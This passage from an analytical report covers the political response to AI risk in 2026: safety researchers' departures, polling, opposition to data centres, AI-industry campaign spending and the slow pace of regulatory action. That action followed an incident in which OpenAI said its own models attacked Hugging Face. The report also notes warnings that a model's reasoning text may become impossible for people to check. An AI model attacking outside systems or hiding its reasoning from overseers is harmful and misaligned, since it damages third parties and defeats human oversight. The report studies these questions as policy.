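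Individual departures have drawn attention but have not stopped any work. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI within about a month, criticising its attitude to risk. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote to its board, warning that the text in which a model sets out its reasoning could become impossible for people to check. A research manager at OpenAI replied in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

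### Voters, data centres and campaign money

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025, half of the 5,023 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections said AI would harm society more than help it. These figures do not measure a change in opinion, because the questions were different and the second poll covered only voters.

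It is less clear whether this unease decides votes. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports that 56 per cent of voters in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. But shortly before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote. People tend to call an issue important when a pollster names it but leave it out when they have to make their own list. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so its results can't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of a coup.

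Opposition to data centres is the public response that most directly limits power, because it can deny developers computing capacity. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over the two years to March 2025. In 2026 the issue reached state-wide races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both used voters' unease about data centres to help defeat Republican incumbents.

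Local opponents of data centres mostly object to noise, water use and electricity prices, and a developer that can't build in one county may build in another. Building fewer data centres would slow the next generation of models, but it would not stop insiders from using the current one.

The industry spent heavily to influence the same elections, on both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light regulation, raised $125 million from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The two networks' results are hard to compare:

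| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Contest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Bores lost his primary even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future, so money from AI donors did not by itself decide the result. The two largest AI networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS. The Intercept concluded that the industry cut back once it saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. Brockman withdrew a further gift of $25 million in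 September.

Anthropic's money helped elect people who want to regulate AI, including legislators who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California. In a loose sense, one developer was helping others restrain the whole industry, itself included. But legislators whose campaigns benefited from Anthropic's money might hesitate to investigate the company, and insiders seeking power could work there as easily as at OpenAI.

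### Has balancing begun?

Representative Greg Casar called the elections an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and some evidence supports him. Within four months of the Hugging Face attack, the FTC, the European Commission, members of both parties in Congress and several states had all put questions or claims to OpenAI. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January, and Senator Ed Markey has promised a large number of them. Few of the historical opponents moved this fast against a firm; Parliament, for example, took 16 years to put a real limit on the East India Company.

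Most of this still counts as friction, however, under the test for "soft balancing" that Kaufman and colleagues report. By early December no regulator or court had fined a leading developer over the attack, taken away its computing power or made it give outsiders lasting access to its unreleased models. Most of the opponents also worked separately, each with its own questions and deadline, which let OpenAI refer one of them to OpenAI's own report.

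The dates give a rough measure of response time. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, so after that nobody had to spend time finding its source.

| Step | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|
| First binding EU requests to AI developers | 39 |
| Senator Hawley's letter | 50 |
| White House accord | 70 |
| FTC demands for documents | 85 |
| EU questions about specific incidents | 108 |
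| Deadline for outside auditors under the accord | 163 |
| Deadline for minimum internal standards under the accord | 194 |

If the companies keep to the accord, the first outside auditors will be in place more than five months after an incident whose cause was public from the start. OpenAI has since launched two new versions of its leading model, so the auditors will be checking different systems from those that attacked Hugging Face. Five months would be quick enough for an eighteen-month window, but hidden misuse could go unnoticed for most of a nine-month window, leaving too little time to bring in auditors.

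The new Congress could speed up the next response by acting before another incident. The law doesn't require committees to wait for a breach before they subpoena a developer to find out who may use its unreleased models, which safeguards each person can switch off and what the access logs record. Passing a bill with penalties would be harder, because President Trump prefers self-policing and could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. The administration's AI task force is due to report on risks and opportunities around 1 February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).
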